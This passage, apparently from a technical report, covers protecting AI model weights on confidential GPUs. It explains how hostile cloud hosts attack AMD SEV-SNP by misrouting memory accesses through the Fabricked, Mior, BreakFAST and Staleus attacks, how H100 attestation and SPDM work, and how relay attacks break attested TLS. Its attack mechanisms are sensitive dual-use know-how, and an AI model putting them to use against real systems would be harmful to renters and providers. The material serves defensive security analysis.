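The main reason is speed, because encryption and tamper checks would use up memory bandwidth. Language models are especially sensitive to lost bandwidth. To generate one token for one user, a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each reads about 16 GB of weights, so its speed depends mostly on how fast the memory can supply them. Trusting the package also let Volos and colleagues leave the GPU's cores and memory controller unchanged.

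Few researchers have directly disputed this choice for HBM. The doubts mostly concern cases where trusting the package isn't enough. Wang, Huang and colleagues worry about the separate memory chips on cheaper cards. Another case is tampering during assembly, which Volos and colleagues left out of their threat model and which checks at the data centre would be unlikely to find.

Even if opening a package would probably destroy the chip, that risk would deter a thief with one stolen card more than a data-centre operator, who might have thousands of GPUs. The weights of a leading model are worth far more than a few broken GPUs, so the operator could keep trying after many failures. But the probe would have to work on a GPU that was running and had passed attestation, because the plaintext is there only while the renter is using it. That is much harder than taking apart a dead chip, and Gu and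 colleagues cite no case of anyone doing it.

Leaving the GPU's protected memory in plaintext also makes software failures more serious. A hypervisor that got past the GPU's block on that region, through an overlooked register or a firmware flaw, could read and copy the weights, whereas one that gets past the access checks on a confidential VM's memory still finds ciphertext. Encrypting the GPU's memory would help only if the path the attacker used didn't decrypt the data automatically.

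NVIDIA advertises that its newer Vera Rubin system protects GPU "execution, memory, and register states". This protection could be encryption or only the same kind of access control, and the difference matters most to a renter who worries about the data centre's staff.

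## Remapped addresses and misrouted memory accesses

A hostile host can redirect the renter's memory accesses without changing the renter's code or data. The renter's software may write a secret to the correct address, but the secret goes to a location the host can read. The software may also read from the correct address and get data the host chose. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published four attacks that corrupt the path between AMD's security processor and main memory. Each lets a hostile hypervisor read and change a confidential VM's memory, which holds the keys that protect the VM's GPU.

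### Five places to redirect an access

The hypervisor writes the nested page tables, so it can move or swap the VM's pages in memory. The same tables determine where the VM's accesses to the GPU go. The hypervisor could map the VM's address for the doorbell register to a page of ordinary memory, intercept each write there and choose whether to forward it to the GPU.

The host can use the IOMMU's tables to redirect traffic that the device starts. When the GPU fetches a buffer by DMA, the host can make the same DMA address lead to a different buffer. NVIDIA's confidential mode would reject most substitutes because their authentication tags wouldn't match, but the queue pointers and SEC2's completion signals have no tags.

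The host also sets each device's BARs, which determine the range of addresses the device responds to. The host can move a BAR to change which addresses reach the device, and ordinary PCIe hardware doesn't stop it from giving two devices overlapping ranges.

The processor may connect to devices through bridges, which let several devices share one connection. Each bridge stores a range of addresses and forwards packets in that range to the devices behind it. The host sets these ranges too, so it can divert packets meant for the renter's GPU to another card. Some bridges also pass packets directly between two devices behind them, and those packets never reach the IOMMU. A PCIe feature called Access Control Services can force these packets through the IOMMU, but the host decides whether to switch it on.

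The last place where a memory access can be redirected is inside the processor. Many large server processors now consist of several small chips, called chiplets, joined by an internal network that routes each access to either a memory controller or a device.

### A BAR placed over memory

Suppose a server's memory occupies addresses 0 to 7,999, and a card's BAR opens a window at 9,000 to 9,999. Memory address 5,200 holds the number 3. The host then moves the BAR to 5,000, so its window covers 5,000 to 5,999.

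Address 5,200 belongs to two ranges at once, and the hardware needs a rule for which one wins. If memory wins, the move has no effect on the renter. If the device wins, every access to 5,200 goes to position 200 in the card's window:

| Event | BAR left at 9,000 | BAR moved to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The renter's software writes 7 to address 5,200 | Memory holds 7 | The card receives 7, and memory still holds 3 |
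| The software reads address 5,200 | It gets 7 | It gets whatever the card returns |
| The host puts the BAR back at 9,000, and the software reads again | It gets 7 | It gets 3 |

A host that controls the card can now read the number. It can have the card return 7, to hide the change from the software, or return a different number. Once the BAR is back at its old address, the software reads 3, which is genuine but out of date.

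Checking the address wouldn't catch this, because 5,200 is the address the software is supposed to use. Encryption might not help either, because AMD's encryption engine is in the memory controller, and a write that goes to a device never reaches it.

### From hostile GPUs to hostile hosts

Early research on GPUs and the IOMMU treated the GPU as the attacker and the host as the victim. The 2017 study by Zhu, Kim and colleagues that broke PixelVault also showed that, in some circumstances, malware on a GPU could bypass the IOMMU and reach all of the host's physical memory. Some administrators also ran Linux with the IOMMU switched off, or in a mode that let devices use physical addresses unchanged, to gain speed.

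Enabling the IOMMU did not stop GPUBreach, which wrote false values to memory that the GPU was allowed to use. An IOMMU checks the addresses a device writes to but cannot check whether the data is correct.

In confidential computing, the host is the adversary, and it writes the IOMMU's tables. A confidential VM therefore needs a further check the host can't edit.

### How AMD and Intel check the mappings

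AMD's check uses the reverse map table (RMP), which records who owns each 4 KB page of physical memory. If a page belongs to a confidential VM, its entry also holds the one VM address at which the page may appear. The hypervisor still writes the nested page tables, but the processor compares the resulting translation with the RMP before it allows the access.

Suppose a VM's address 10 should lead to physical page 52 and its address 14 to page 80. The hypervisor edits the nested page tables so that address 10 leads to page 80 instead. When the VM reads address 10, the processor follows the tables to page 80 and looks up that page's entry. The entry lists the correct owner but address 14 instead of 10, so the processor raises a fault. The hypervisor can't copy old data back into page 52 either, because it doesn't own that page.

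The hypervisor can request changes to the RMP through special processor instructions, which check each request. Some changes need AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small Arm processor in the same package that runs only AMD's signed firmware. For example, only the PSP can move a VM's page from one physical location to another (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, *BREAKFAST*).

The RMP also limits DMA. When SEV-SNP starts, the PSP gives the IOMMU the RMP's location, and the IOMMU blocks every device from memory that the hypervisor doesn't own. A GPU can reach the staging buffers, which count as the hypervisor's memory, but it can't reach the VM's private pages, whatever the host has written in the IOMMU's own tables.

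The table is in main memory, where its own entries protect it, but those entries don't exist yet at start-up. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) calls this a "Catch-22". AMD's solution is to have the PSP fill in the table, so the security of the whole system depends heavily on the PSP's first writes.

Intel TDX prevents the hypervisor from writing the page tables for a VM's private memory, instead of checking them afterwards. Intel-signed software called the TDX module writes them. The hypervisor has to ask the module to add a page, and the VM has to accept the page before using it. One bit of each address marks the memory as private or shared. The hypervisor still writes the tables for shared memory, which includes the staging buffers.

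Both designs also assume that memory keeps what the processor writes to it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) broke this assumption with a small circuit board that makes writes disappear.

Neither the RMP nor the private page tables guarantee that an address in a GPU's BAR still leads to that GPU. This gap is tolerable in NVIDIA's confidential mode because the GPU and the VM encrypt and authenticate the important traffic themselves. A GPU without that encryption needs another way to ensure that its BAR addresses still lead to it.

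### HIX: freezing the route to the GPU

HIX, the 2019 research design that protects an unmodified GPU by changing the processor, fixes both ends of the route between the GPU and its driver. The driver runs in an SGX enclave, and the processor records that the GPU's registers and memory windows belong to that enclave. If the operating system maps those windows into another program, the processor's page-table hardware blocks the access.

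Without further protection, the operating system could defeat this by moving the GPU's BAR to an address it controls, or by changing a bridge so that packets go to another card. HIX therefore also changes the PCIe root complex, the part of the processor where the PCIe links begin. Once the enclave has taken over the GPU, the root complex rejects any attempt to change the GPU's BARs or the address ranges of the bridges on the way to it, so the enclave's correct addresses keep leading to the same device.

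HIX stops the attack in the worked example, but it does not stop an attacker from tapping the link or replacing the card, because neither requires changing a register. Ordinary processors also lack HIX's locks, although a later industry standard, TDISP, includes locking a device's configuration.

HIX freezes the base address registers (BARs) and the bridges, which were the obvious places to attack. The 2026 attacks on AMD instead targeted the network inside the processor.

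### The network inside AMD's processors

AMD calls this network Infinity Fabric. According to XCA, the ETH Zurich researchers' website on what they call interconnect corruption attacks, it has two parts. The data fabric carries reads and writes between the cores, the memory controllers and the devices. The control fabric holds the settings of the components on the chip, including the IOMMU and the memory controllers.

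Software that AMD doesn't trust has to configure some of this. Only the maker of a motherboard knows which slots and devices are on it, so the board's boot firmware sets up the routes to them. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) explains that Intel supplies signed software for this kind of work. AMD lets the board's firmware program certain routing registers almost freely and relies on the PSP to check the result before SEV-SNP starts.

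The PSP itself depends on the fabric, because much of the data it uses to create confidential VMs and sign their attestation reports is in main memory. If the fabric sends the PSP's reads and writes to the wrong place, the PSP's own checks offer little protection.

All four attacks end by abusing the debugging feature of confidential VMs. If a renter creates a VM with debugging allowed, the hypervisor can have the PSP decrypt or overwrite the VM's pages. The renter allows or forbids debugging in a policy that is fixed at launch and shown in the attestation report. The PSP stores this policy in the encrypted guest context page. An attacker who can turn on debugging for a VM whose renter has forbidden it doesn't need the VM's encryption key, because the PSP will decrypt the pages.

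### Fabricked: writes that never reach memory

The Fabricked attack requires control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, which the adversary already has under AMD's threat model. It doesn't require physical access. To check that nothing verifies the boot firmware, Schlüter and colleagues replaced one of its modules with their own code, and SEV-SNP still started normally.

The researchers found that the firmware couldn't change the routes to main memory, which the PSP sets, but could change the routes to devices. Tom's Hardware explains that the boot firmware is supposed to send the PSP a request to lock the routing registers when it has finished with them. Malicious firmware can skip this request, which leaves the registers writable even after SEV-SNP has started.

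By itself, this flaw would be nearly harmless, because SEV-SNP doesn't use device addresses for anything important. But the fabric had a second flaw. It checked the PSP's accesses against the device routes first, and a match there overrode the memory routes, even though accesses to memory should follow the memory routes according to the documentation. In the worked example, the access therefore goes to the device.

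The attacker therefore places a device route over the part of memory that holds the RMP. When the PSP writes the table's first entries, the fabric sends them to a device instead of to memory. The table's memory starts out filled with zeros, so without those entries it lacks the protections that should keep the hypervisor out. Schlüter and colleagues used this to enable debugging on a running VM and forge attestation reports.

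AMD's advisory *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to PSP firmware that didn't verify the lock. It rates the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10 and lists only a loss of integrity. That score seems too low for an attack that can read everything in the VM's memory.

### Mior: a graphics card in place of memory

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts the same table and sends both the reads and writes of the PSP to a device that the attacker controls. The attack needs the hypervisor, the boot firmware and a PCIe device. *Mior* describes it as unrelated to Fabricked's flaw or the fix for that flaw.

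The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers used a graphics card because they believe the PSP reads its values back after writing them. A graphics card has its own memory and can return what the PSP wrote, like the card in the worked example that returns 7. Start-up finishes without an error, but part of the real RMP stays uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself.

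The team then switched on debugging for a VM whose owner had forbidden it, after which the PSP would decrypt or overwrite the VM's pages on request. All 1,000 attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News. In another test, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software. Both tests succeeded with AMD's ciphertext hiding switched on. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a VM's memory.

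The researchers modified the boot firmware to leave the routing settings unlocked. Having to change the firmware makes the attack harder for an intruder who has broken into the hypervisor, but not for a data-centre operator, who installs the firmware anyway.

### BreakFAST: borrowing the security processor's privileges

Fabricked and Mior have to corrupt the machine before SEV-SNP starts, whereas BreakFAST works on a running machine and requires only control of the hypervisor. It takes 1 to 25 milliseconds, and Giersfeld and colleagues report that it succeeded every time without any knowledge of the victim VM.

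The attack begins with components inside the processor, such as the power management unit. Each has a window of registers and a base address that sets where the window appears, much like a BAR. The researchers found that the hypervisor could change these base addresses, even while SEV-SNP was active. It could then read the registers, but the hardware rejected some writes and ignored others.

AMD gives each source of an access a trust level from 0 (most trusted) to 7 (least trusted). The hypervisor's accesses have level 7 and the PSP's have level 0, so the PSP can write where the hypervisor can't. The hypervisor can legitimately have the PSP write to memory, for example to move a page.

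BreakFAST combines the two. The hypervisor places a component's window over memory that belongs to a VM it controls, then has the PSP write there. The PSP checks that the address is ordinary memory it is allowed to change, and the check passes. But the fabric delivers the write to the component, with the PSP's privileges. This is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker gets a more privileged party to misuse its authority.

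Most of these components have no public documentation, so the team had to search for a useful target for the writes. They found FASTREG, an undocumented component that exposes the control fabric's address space through an ordinary window of memory addresses. Through it, the PSP's misdirected writes could reach the IOMMU's settings and turn off its SEV-SNP checks.

Devices under the hypervisor's control could then read and write confidential VMs' memory by DMA. A device has no key to decrypt that memory, but overwriting the right data was enough to enable debugging and to forge attestation. One of these devices could be another accelerator in the same server.

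Giersfeld and colleagues trace the attack to three design decisions. The PSP uses its highest privilege for the hypervisor's requests even when the task doesn't need it. The hypervisor can place the components' windows over memory. When a window covers memory, the fabric sends the PSP's access to the component instead of to memory. Correcting any one of these should break this attack, but attackers could still exploit the other two.

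### Staleus: the right address, an old copy

Staleus doesn't send an access to the wrong place. It makes the PSP see an old version of the data at the right address.

Processor cores keep recently used data in caches, so main memory can be out of date. The hardware normally hides this by checking the caches whenever another component uses memory. These checks take time, so PCIe lets a device mark an access as able to skip them. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found a setting that marks all the PSP's accesses this way, and the hypervisor could change it.

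Suppose a core's cache holds 9 for some address while memory still holds 4. The PSP reads the address and gets 4. If the PSP writes 5 to memory, the core may later copy its 9 back and erase the 5. A hypervisor that controls when the core copies its value back can hide its own changes from the PSP or undo the PSP's.

The researchers used this to forge the guest context page, which gave them the debug permission and therefore access to the VM's memory. They also injected code into a fully attested VM and biased the Linux kernel's random number generator. A VM with predictable random numbers could choose guessable keys when it sets up a session with its GPU.

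Schlüter and Shinde found the setting with the help of register names in the Linux kernel for AMD's 2017 Vega GPUs. AMD's public code for its processors left out the relevant definitions, but its GPUs also use Infinity Fabric, so they could use the GPU names to work out which settings to look for on a server processor.

AMD and the researchers disagree about how practical the attack is. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that exploiting the flaw depends on a race condition and needs precise timing. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reports that the attack had a 100% success rate and didn't require single-stepping the VM or running any particular code inside it. The accounts may differ because AMD focuses on the VM's own updates getting lost while the PSP copies a page, whereas the researchers attacked the PSP's metadata. The measured success rate is the better guide for a renter.

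### Affected processors and fixes

AMD sends its fixes to server makers, which build them into BIOS updates that the data centre then has to install. The dates below are therefore the earliest a renter could have benefited. In AMD's EPYC line of server processors, the 7003 series uses the Zen 3 design, the 8004 and 9004 series use Zen 4, and the 9005 series uses Zen 5.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Processors | AMD's response |
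|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Fixes cover EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | CVE-2025-54510; firmware released from 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Shown on Zen 4 and Zen 5; fixes also cover one of the two flaws on EPYC 7003 | CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972; firmware released on the same dates |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Shown on EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) | CVE-2025-54509; AMD accepted the flaw as in scope and issued an advisory |
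| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a PCIe device | Shown on EPYC 9135; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | PSP firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December 2026 |

AMD's summary of Fabricked mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but the same advisory lists fixes for the Zen 3 and Zen 4 series, so renters can't assume from the summary that older processors are unaffected.

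The renter can check remotely that the host has the fix for Fabricked. AMD lists the lowest firmware version to accept in an attestation report, which is 5 on the EPYC 9005 series and 28 on the 8004 and 9004 series. The key that signs the report depends on the firmware version, so a host can't run old firmware and present a valid report with a newer version number.

The fix for BreakFAST is harder for a renter to check. AMD (2026) scores the more serious of BreakFAST's two flaws at 8.5 and warns that it could let an attacker run code on the PSP. But in September 2026, AMD removed the attestation values from this advisory, so the renter may have to take the provider's word that the update is installed.

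Intel's processors have a better record against this group of attacks, partly because nobody has examined them as closely. XCA states that Staleus doesn't apply to Intel TDX or Arm CCA, which don't rely on a separate processor like the PSP. Schlüter and colleagues also considered Intel for Fabricked, but soon gave up because Intel's method of checking its interconnect is proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a published attack is therefore weak evidence that Intel's routing is safe.

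More attacks of this kind on AMD seem likely. The four attacks have different root causes, so AMD has to fix each one separately. XCA argues that the fabric's configuration covers dozens of components with subtle dependencies, too many to test exhaustively or verify formally at scale. A more lasting fix would make the fabric reject any device window that overlaps memory and keep the PSP's own settings out of the hypervisor's reach.

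### What happens to the accelerator

The four attacks defeat the protection of the renter's GPU without touching the GPU or relying on a flaw in it, because NVIDIA's confidential mode treats the VM as the GPU's rightful owner. Gu and colleagues' test server uses processors from the affected EPYC 9004 series.

A host that can read the VM's memory can take prompts and results before the VM encrypts them or after it decrypts them. It can also copy the session keys and message counters and use them to decrypt the traffic in the staging buffers, including any traffic it recorded earlier that was encrypted with the same keys.

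The serving software may have discarded the VM's copy of the weights by then, since it can do so after loading the model. But a host that can write to the VM can still change the driver or the serving program to copy the weights out of the GPU. The GPU would encrypt them in transit, but with keys the host already has. The block on outside access to the compute protected region wouldn't apply, because the request would come from the renter's own VM.

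The GPU's attestation report wouldn't reveal any of this, because it would accurately describe a genuine GPU with approved firmware. If the host has also forged the VM's report, the renter's key server receives two reports that pass its checks and releases the model's key to a VM running the host's software.

With BreakFAST, the host can wait until the VM has passed attestation and loaded the model, then break in within milliseconds. Repeating attestation during the job wouldn't reliably help, because the attacker can forge the reports. The renter's best defense is to refuse vulnerable firmware before sending any keys, which is possible only where AMD publishes a version number to check.

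## Checking the identity and firmware of the device

Encryption between a confidential VM and a GPU does not protect the data if the attacker controls the device at the other end. The host controls what the VM finds on its PCIe link, so it could present an emulated GPU, a program that responds as an H100 would. The VM would agree on keys with this program and send it every prompt, which the program could then decrypt. If the program passed the work to a real GPU and returned the answers, the renter might notice only a delay. The host could also swap in a card it has tampered with, or load old firmware with publicly known flaws onto a genuine card.

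Attestation is the defence against all of these, but Wang and colleagues found that most of the 51 designs in their survey lack something they need to do it correctly. Some, such as Honeycomb for AMD GPUs, have no attestation module on the accelerator.

### The H100's chain of checks

Gu and colleagues reconstructed the H100's checks by intercepting calls in the driver and in nvTrust, NVIDIA's attestation tools. Every step relies on NVIDIA for something the renter can't verify:

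| Step | Attack it stops | What the renter trusts NVIDIA to do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Altered VBIOS or other firmware | Guard its signing keys and sign only sound firmware |
| Identity key fused into the chip | An emulated GPU | Keep no usable copy of the key |
| Attestation key derived from the firmware | One firmware version signing as another | Build the start-up code correctly |
| Certificate chain | A false identity under a substituted root certificate | Certify only real GPUs |
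| SPDM handshake | Interception of the keys, or a swap of cards afterwards | Implement the protocol correctly in closed firmware |
| Revocation checks | A GPU or certificate known to be compromised | Revoke promptly and answer queries honestly |
| Signed report | A replayed report | Measure everything that matters |
| Reference values | Firmware that differs from the approved version | Publish correct values and withdraw unsafe versions |
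| Ready state | Work sent to a GPU before the checks finish | Enforce the setting in the driver and GPU |

### Secure boot

In secure boot, each piece of firmware runs only after an earlier piece has checked its signature. The H100 starts from code fixed in the chip. This code checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor that starts before the GPU's other engines. Some systems also have a separate Microchip controller that checks the same firmware.

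The GPU System Processor (GSP) gets its firmware from the driver, which makes updates easy. But the firmware has to pass through memory that the host can write:

1. The driver places two files there, a small loader and the GSP's main firmware.
2. It sends the FSP the loader's address, along with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the loader and checks its signature.
4. The loader copies the main firmware into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.

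The GPU must copy a file out of shared memory and then check the copy. If it checked the file before copying it, the host could replace the file in between.

Secure boot doesn't stop the host from installing an old version that NVIDIA signed, so a later step has to catch this.

### The keys and the five certificates

NVIDIA burns a different identity key into the fuses of each GPU during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, only the security processor, SEC2, can read it. The GPU uses a second key to sign its reports, which it derives at start-up from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware:

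attestation key = F(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The attestation key changes when the measured firmware changes, so an attacker who extracts the key from a flawed version doesn't get the key for the repaired one.

Five certificates link this key to NVIDIA. The attestation certificate contains the public half of the attestation key and is signed with the identity key. The chain continues through the device identity certificate, a provisioner certificate and a model certificate to NVIDIA's root certificate, which is self-signed. The GPU supplies the first two certificates, and the driver supplies the other three.

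Anyone can make a root certificate and sign four more beneath it, so a compromised driver could supply a complete false chain for an emulated GPU. The verifier, a program inside the confidential VM, prevents this by replacing the root certificate it receives with its own copy. It then checks the signatures and queries NVIDIA's online service to see whether any certificate has been revoked.

The host controls the VM's network connection, so it can block revocation queries. If the verifier accepts the device when it gets no reply, the host can hide a revocation. Rejecting the device is safer for a renter with valuable weights, although an outage at NVIDIA can then stop new jobs from starting.

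### The SPDM handshake

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is an industry protocol, also used by the TDISP standard, for identifying a device and agreeing on keys with it. On an H100, NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver and the GSP perform the SPDM handshake with each other, and all the session keys are derived from the resulting master secret.

Handshakes of this kind use a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The driver picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, and the GPU picks y and sends gʸ. Both can then compute gˣʸ, but someone who records only the two messages can't.

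An emulated GPU could run one key exchange with the VM and another with a real H100, while passing the real card's certificates and report to the VM. SPDM defends against this by having the device sign the exchange with a key authenticated by its certificates. The emulator can't produce that signature for a value it generated itself. If it forwards the real card's gʸ instead, it can't compute the shared secret. The verifier must check that the same GPU signed both the key exchange and the report.

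The handshake also protects against the host swapping the card after attestation. The new card doesn't have the master secret, so the VM rejects its messages.

But the driver has to process messages from the device before anyone has verified it. So an emulated GPU might exploit a driver flaw, such as the unchecked queue counts that Lin and colleagues found, without passing attestation.

### The report and the reference values

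The verifier then requests the report and sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The GPU signs the nonce along with its measurements. Without the nonce, the host could save a report from a healthy GPU, install different firmware and send the old report.

The confidential VM's attestation report also needs protection against replay. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system whose reports originally contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client. An attacker who broke into a machine once could have saved its report and connection keys and reused them indefinitely.

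Each of the 64 records in an H100's report contains a hash of one component or setting, its size and a description of the measurement type. A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. The verifier uses these versions to download the matching files of approved values from NVIDIA, and checks the files' certificates against another local root. It then compares the measurements with the approved values, and verification fails if any of them differ.

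This comparison doesn't detect a downgrade to older firmware, because the verifier chooses the reference file by the version listed in the report. Suppose version 6 of the VBIOS fixes a flaw in version 5. If the host installs version 5, the verifier fetches the values for version 5 and everything matches. To stop the downgrade, NVIDIA has to withdraw approval of version 5, or the renter has to set a minimum version.

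WhatsApp's client sets such a minimum for AMD's processor firmware. Trail of Bits explains that the client takes the version from data that AMD has signed, which compromised firmware can't forge. The firmware's own report of its version would be weaker evidence.

### The ready state

If every check passes, the user can switch the GPU to the ready state, and programs in the VM can start using it. NVIDIA warns operators not to turn this setting off after attestation, because the driver will then fail to load until they reset the whole VM.

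The setting safeguards against mistakes, but it proves nothing to a remote renter. Software inside the VM controls it, and a VM without a verifier could mark the GPU as ready without checking anything. The renter therefore has to know what software the VM is running.

### Joining the two reports

Checking the VM's report and the GPU's report separately isn't enough. A host could attach an emulated GPU to a genuine confidential VM and send the renter a report from a real H100 in another server. Both reports would pass, but the H100 would have no connection to the VM that receives the data.

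One solution is to run the GPU check inside the VM. The VM's report then shows that it started with software that includes the verifier, and the renter trusts this software to reject a fake GPU. The measurements have to cover the verifier and its settings, or the host could start the VM with the check turned off.

The renter can also check both reports directly, if the VM's report contains a hash of the GPU's. AMD's reports have a field for this kind of data, which the VM fills in and AMD's firmware signs without interpreting it. A suitable value would be:

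report data = H(renter's nonce ∥ VM's public key ∥ GPU's report)

Here H is a hash function and ∥ joins the values. If the host substitutes another GPU's report, the hash no longer matches. The public key links both reports to the connection over which the renter will send the model's decryption key.

None of this helps if the attacker can forge the VM's report, whether with a stolen attestation key or by corrupting the machine. XCA describes forging AMD attestation reports with Mior, and De Meulemeester and colleagues forged Intel TDX reports with their memory interposer.

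### Diversion to another machine

The renter's connection normally uses TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. In ordinary TLS, a certificate shows that the server holds the key for a name, such as a company's web address. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the renter also learns what software the server is running.

Some versions replace the ordinary certificate with the report. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal called TLS-a from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains TLS. They found that neither verifies which server the client has reached, so an attacker who controls the network can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a trusted execution environment.

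Suppose a renter wants to connect to a server in Frankfurt, and an attacker has the same type of server at home with a tap on its memory. The attacker runs the renter's software on that server and diverts the renter's connection to it. The attestation report is genuine and lists the expected software, so the renter sends the model's key to a machine whose memory the attacker can read. Sardar and colleagues point out that one compromised machine anywhere in the world could be enough to break every such connection.

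### Seven bindings that failed

In a relay attack, the client checks a genuine report from the intended machine, but its encrypted connection ends at the attacker. The findings on diversion and relay attacks are separate, although SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) presents them as one flaw. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko et al., 2026) explains that the test of seven bindings started from a model in which diversion was already fixed. All seven still allowed relay attacks.

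A binding is the value the server puts in its report to tie the report to the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) list the seven candidates in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*. One of them, the "early exporter", is a value both ends compute from the client's opening message.

| Value in the report | Where developers used it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing |
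| Client's attestation nonce | – |
| Early exporter | – |
| Server's public key | – |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype and Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft |

The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They asked whether this statement always holds:

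If a client accepts report R on a connection with secret x, and a server issued R on a connection with secret y, then x = y.

If x and y can differ, the report came from a different connection. The researchers tested three secrets: the Diffie-Hellman secret, the key that protects the rest of the handshake, and the key that protects the data afterwards. The renter needs the third, but the researchers concluded that a report sent during the handshake may be unable to guarantee it by itself.

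When the report contains only the client's nonce, the attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine server and return the resulting report. Adding the server's public key makes this harder, because the attacker also needs the matching private key. With that key, the attack works as follows:

1. The renter opens a connection and sends the nonce 812. The attacker intercepts it.
2. The attacker connects to the genuine server and sends 812.
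3. The server returns a report that contains 812 and its public key.
4. The attacker passes the report to the renter, but completes the handshake with its own Diffie-Hellman number and signs it with the stolen private key.
5. The renter finds the right nonce, public key and signature, and sends data that the attacker can decrypt.

This is less alarming than a flaw that works against any server, because it requires a stolen key. But attackers can get such a key without physical access to the machine, through a software bug, a service that supplies keys to the VM from outside, or poor random numbers. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could return weak random values while signalling success. They don't show that this flaw exposed a key in any of these systems.

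They also compare the relay flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with Fabricked's 5.9, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that claim, because Fabricked's looks too low and TEE.fail has none.

### Affected systems and their fixes

The researchers first told a developer about the relay flaw in October 2025. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* later acknowledged it, and *CVE-2026-33697* lists the affected versions of that system. The other dates come from Sardar and colleagues:

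| System | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | Advisory in March 2026; new design in version 0.9.0 |
| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Archived on 22 July 2026 |
| IETF draft on TLS attestation | Withdrawn by its authors on 23 July 2026 |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Advisory on 29 July 2026; fix in version 1.16.0 |
| Privasys | Advisories on 3 September 2026; moved attestation after the handshake the next day |
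| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | Still vulnerable in September 2026, according to Sardar and colleagues |

At least two of these systems can use GPUs. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), Meta's technical description, covers both NVIDIA's and AMD's confidential modes. Meta revised it on 20 October 2026, so the September verdict may be out of date. Privasys has a TDX build for GPUs, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) lists a critical origin-validation error in versions before 0.6.27.

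Cocos AI now sends its report after the TLS handshake. *Beyond the Identity Crisis* (Oina and Miladinovic) describes a binding that hashes the server's public key together with a value that TLS derives from the connection's secrets and the client's nonce. An attacker with a stolen private key has separate connections to the client and the server, so the TLS-derived values differ.

However, a binding is useful only if the client checks it. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each with a score of 9.1. One covers a flaw that let its software accept AMD reports with an empty or missing binding field.

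Sources disagree about whether Contrast is still vulnerable. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that older versions accepted a valid report from any machine, even one under an attacker's physical control. The title implies that version 1.16.0 fixes this, but Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable in September. They also report that participants in an IETF working group have asked how a client would learn which processor identifiers are legitimate. Any fix that relies on a list of approved machines would face this problem.

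Sardar and colleagues want developers to move attestation from during the handshake to after it. Long-running jobs need repeated checks anyway, so the researchers consider an extra check during the handshake needless complexity. As of March 2026, Sardar (2026) knew of no attacks on attestation done after the handshake.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which still ties the report to the handshake but uses a better value, a hash of the server's gʸ. Although gʸ is public, an attacker who forwards it without knowing y can't compute the connection's secret, and so can't read the data. TLSLatch must first make sure that gʸ comes from an active connection inside the VM. This binding isn't among the seven, and it challenges the researchers' argument that the report must include a shared secret.

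In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the flaw is in one way of binding reports to connections, and that the hardware's root of trust is intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the point about the relay flaw is correct. Replacing the binding doesn't require new processors or GPUs.

Diversion is harder to prevent for a renter who distrusts the data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organisation owns a machine, and assumes that a trustworthy owner prevents physical attacks. This would stop an outsider from diverting the connection to a server at home, but the data centre's operator could still divert it to a compromised server in the same building, because both machines would have the same owner.

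## Encrypted PCIe links and locked device interfaces

NVIDIA's confidential mode needs staging buffers because a confidential VM keeps every device out of its private memory. Two additions to the PCIe standard would let a trusted device access that memory. With Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the ports at both ends of a link encrypt and authenticate packets in hardware. TDISP lets a VM inspect a device's identity and settings, locks those settings, and then opens the VM's private memory to the device's DMA.

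IDE and TDISP both come from the PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, and chip makers can choose whether to support them. Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, describes TDISP as the result of almost two years' work. TDISP combines IDE with SR-IOV, an older feature that lets one card appear as several devices.

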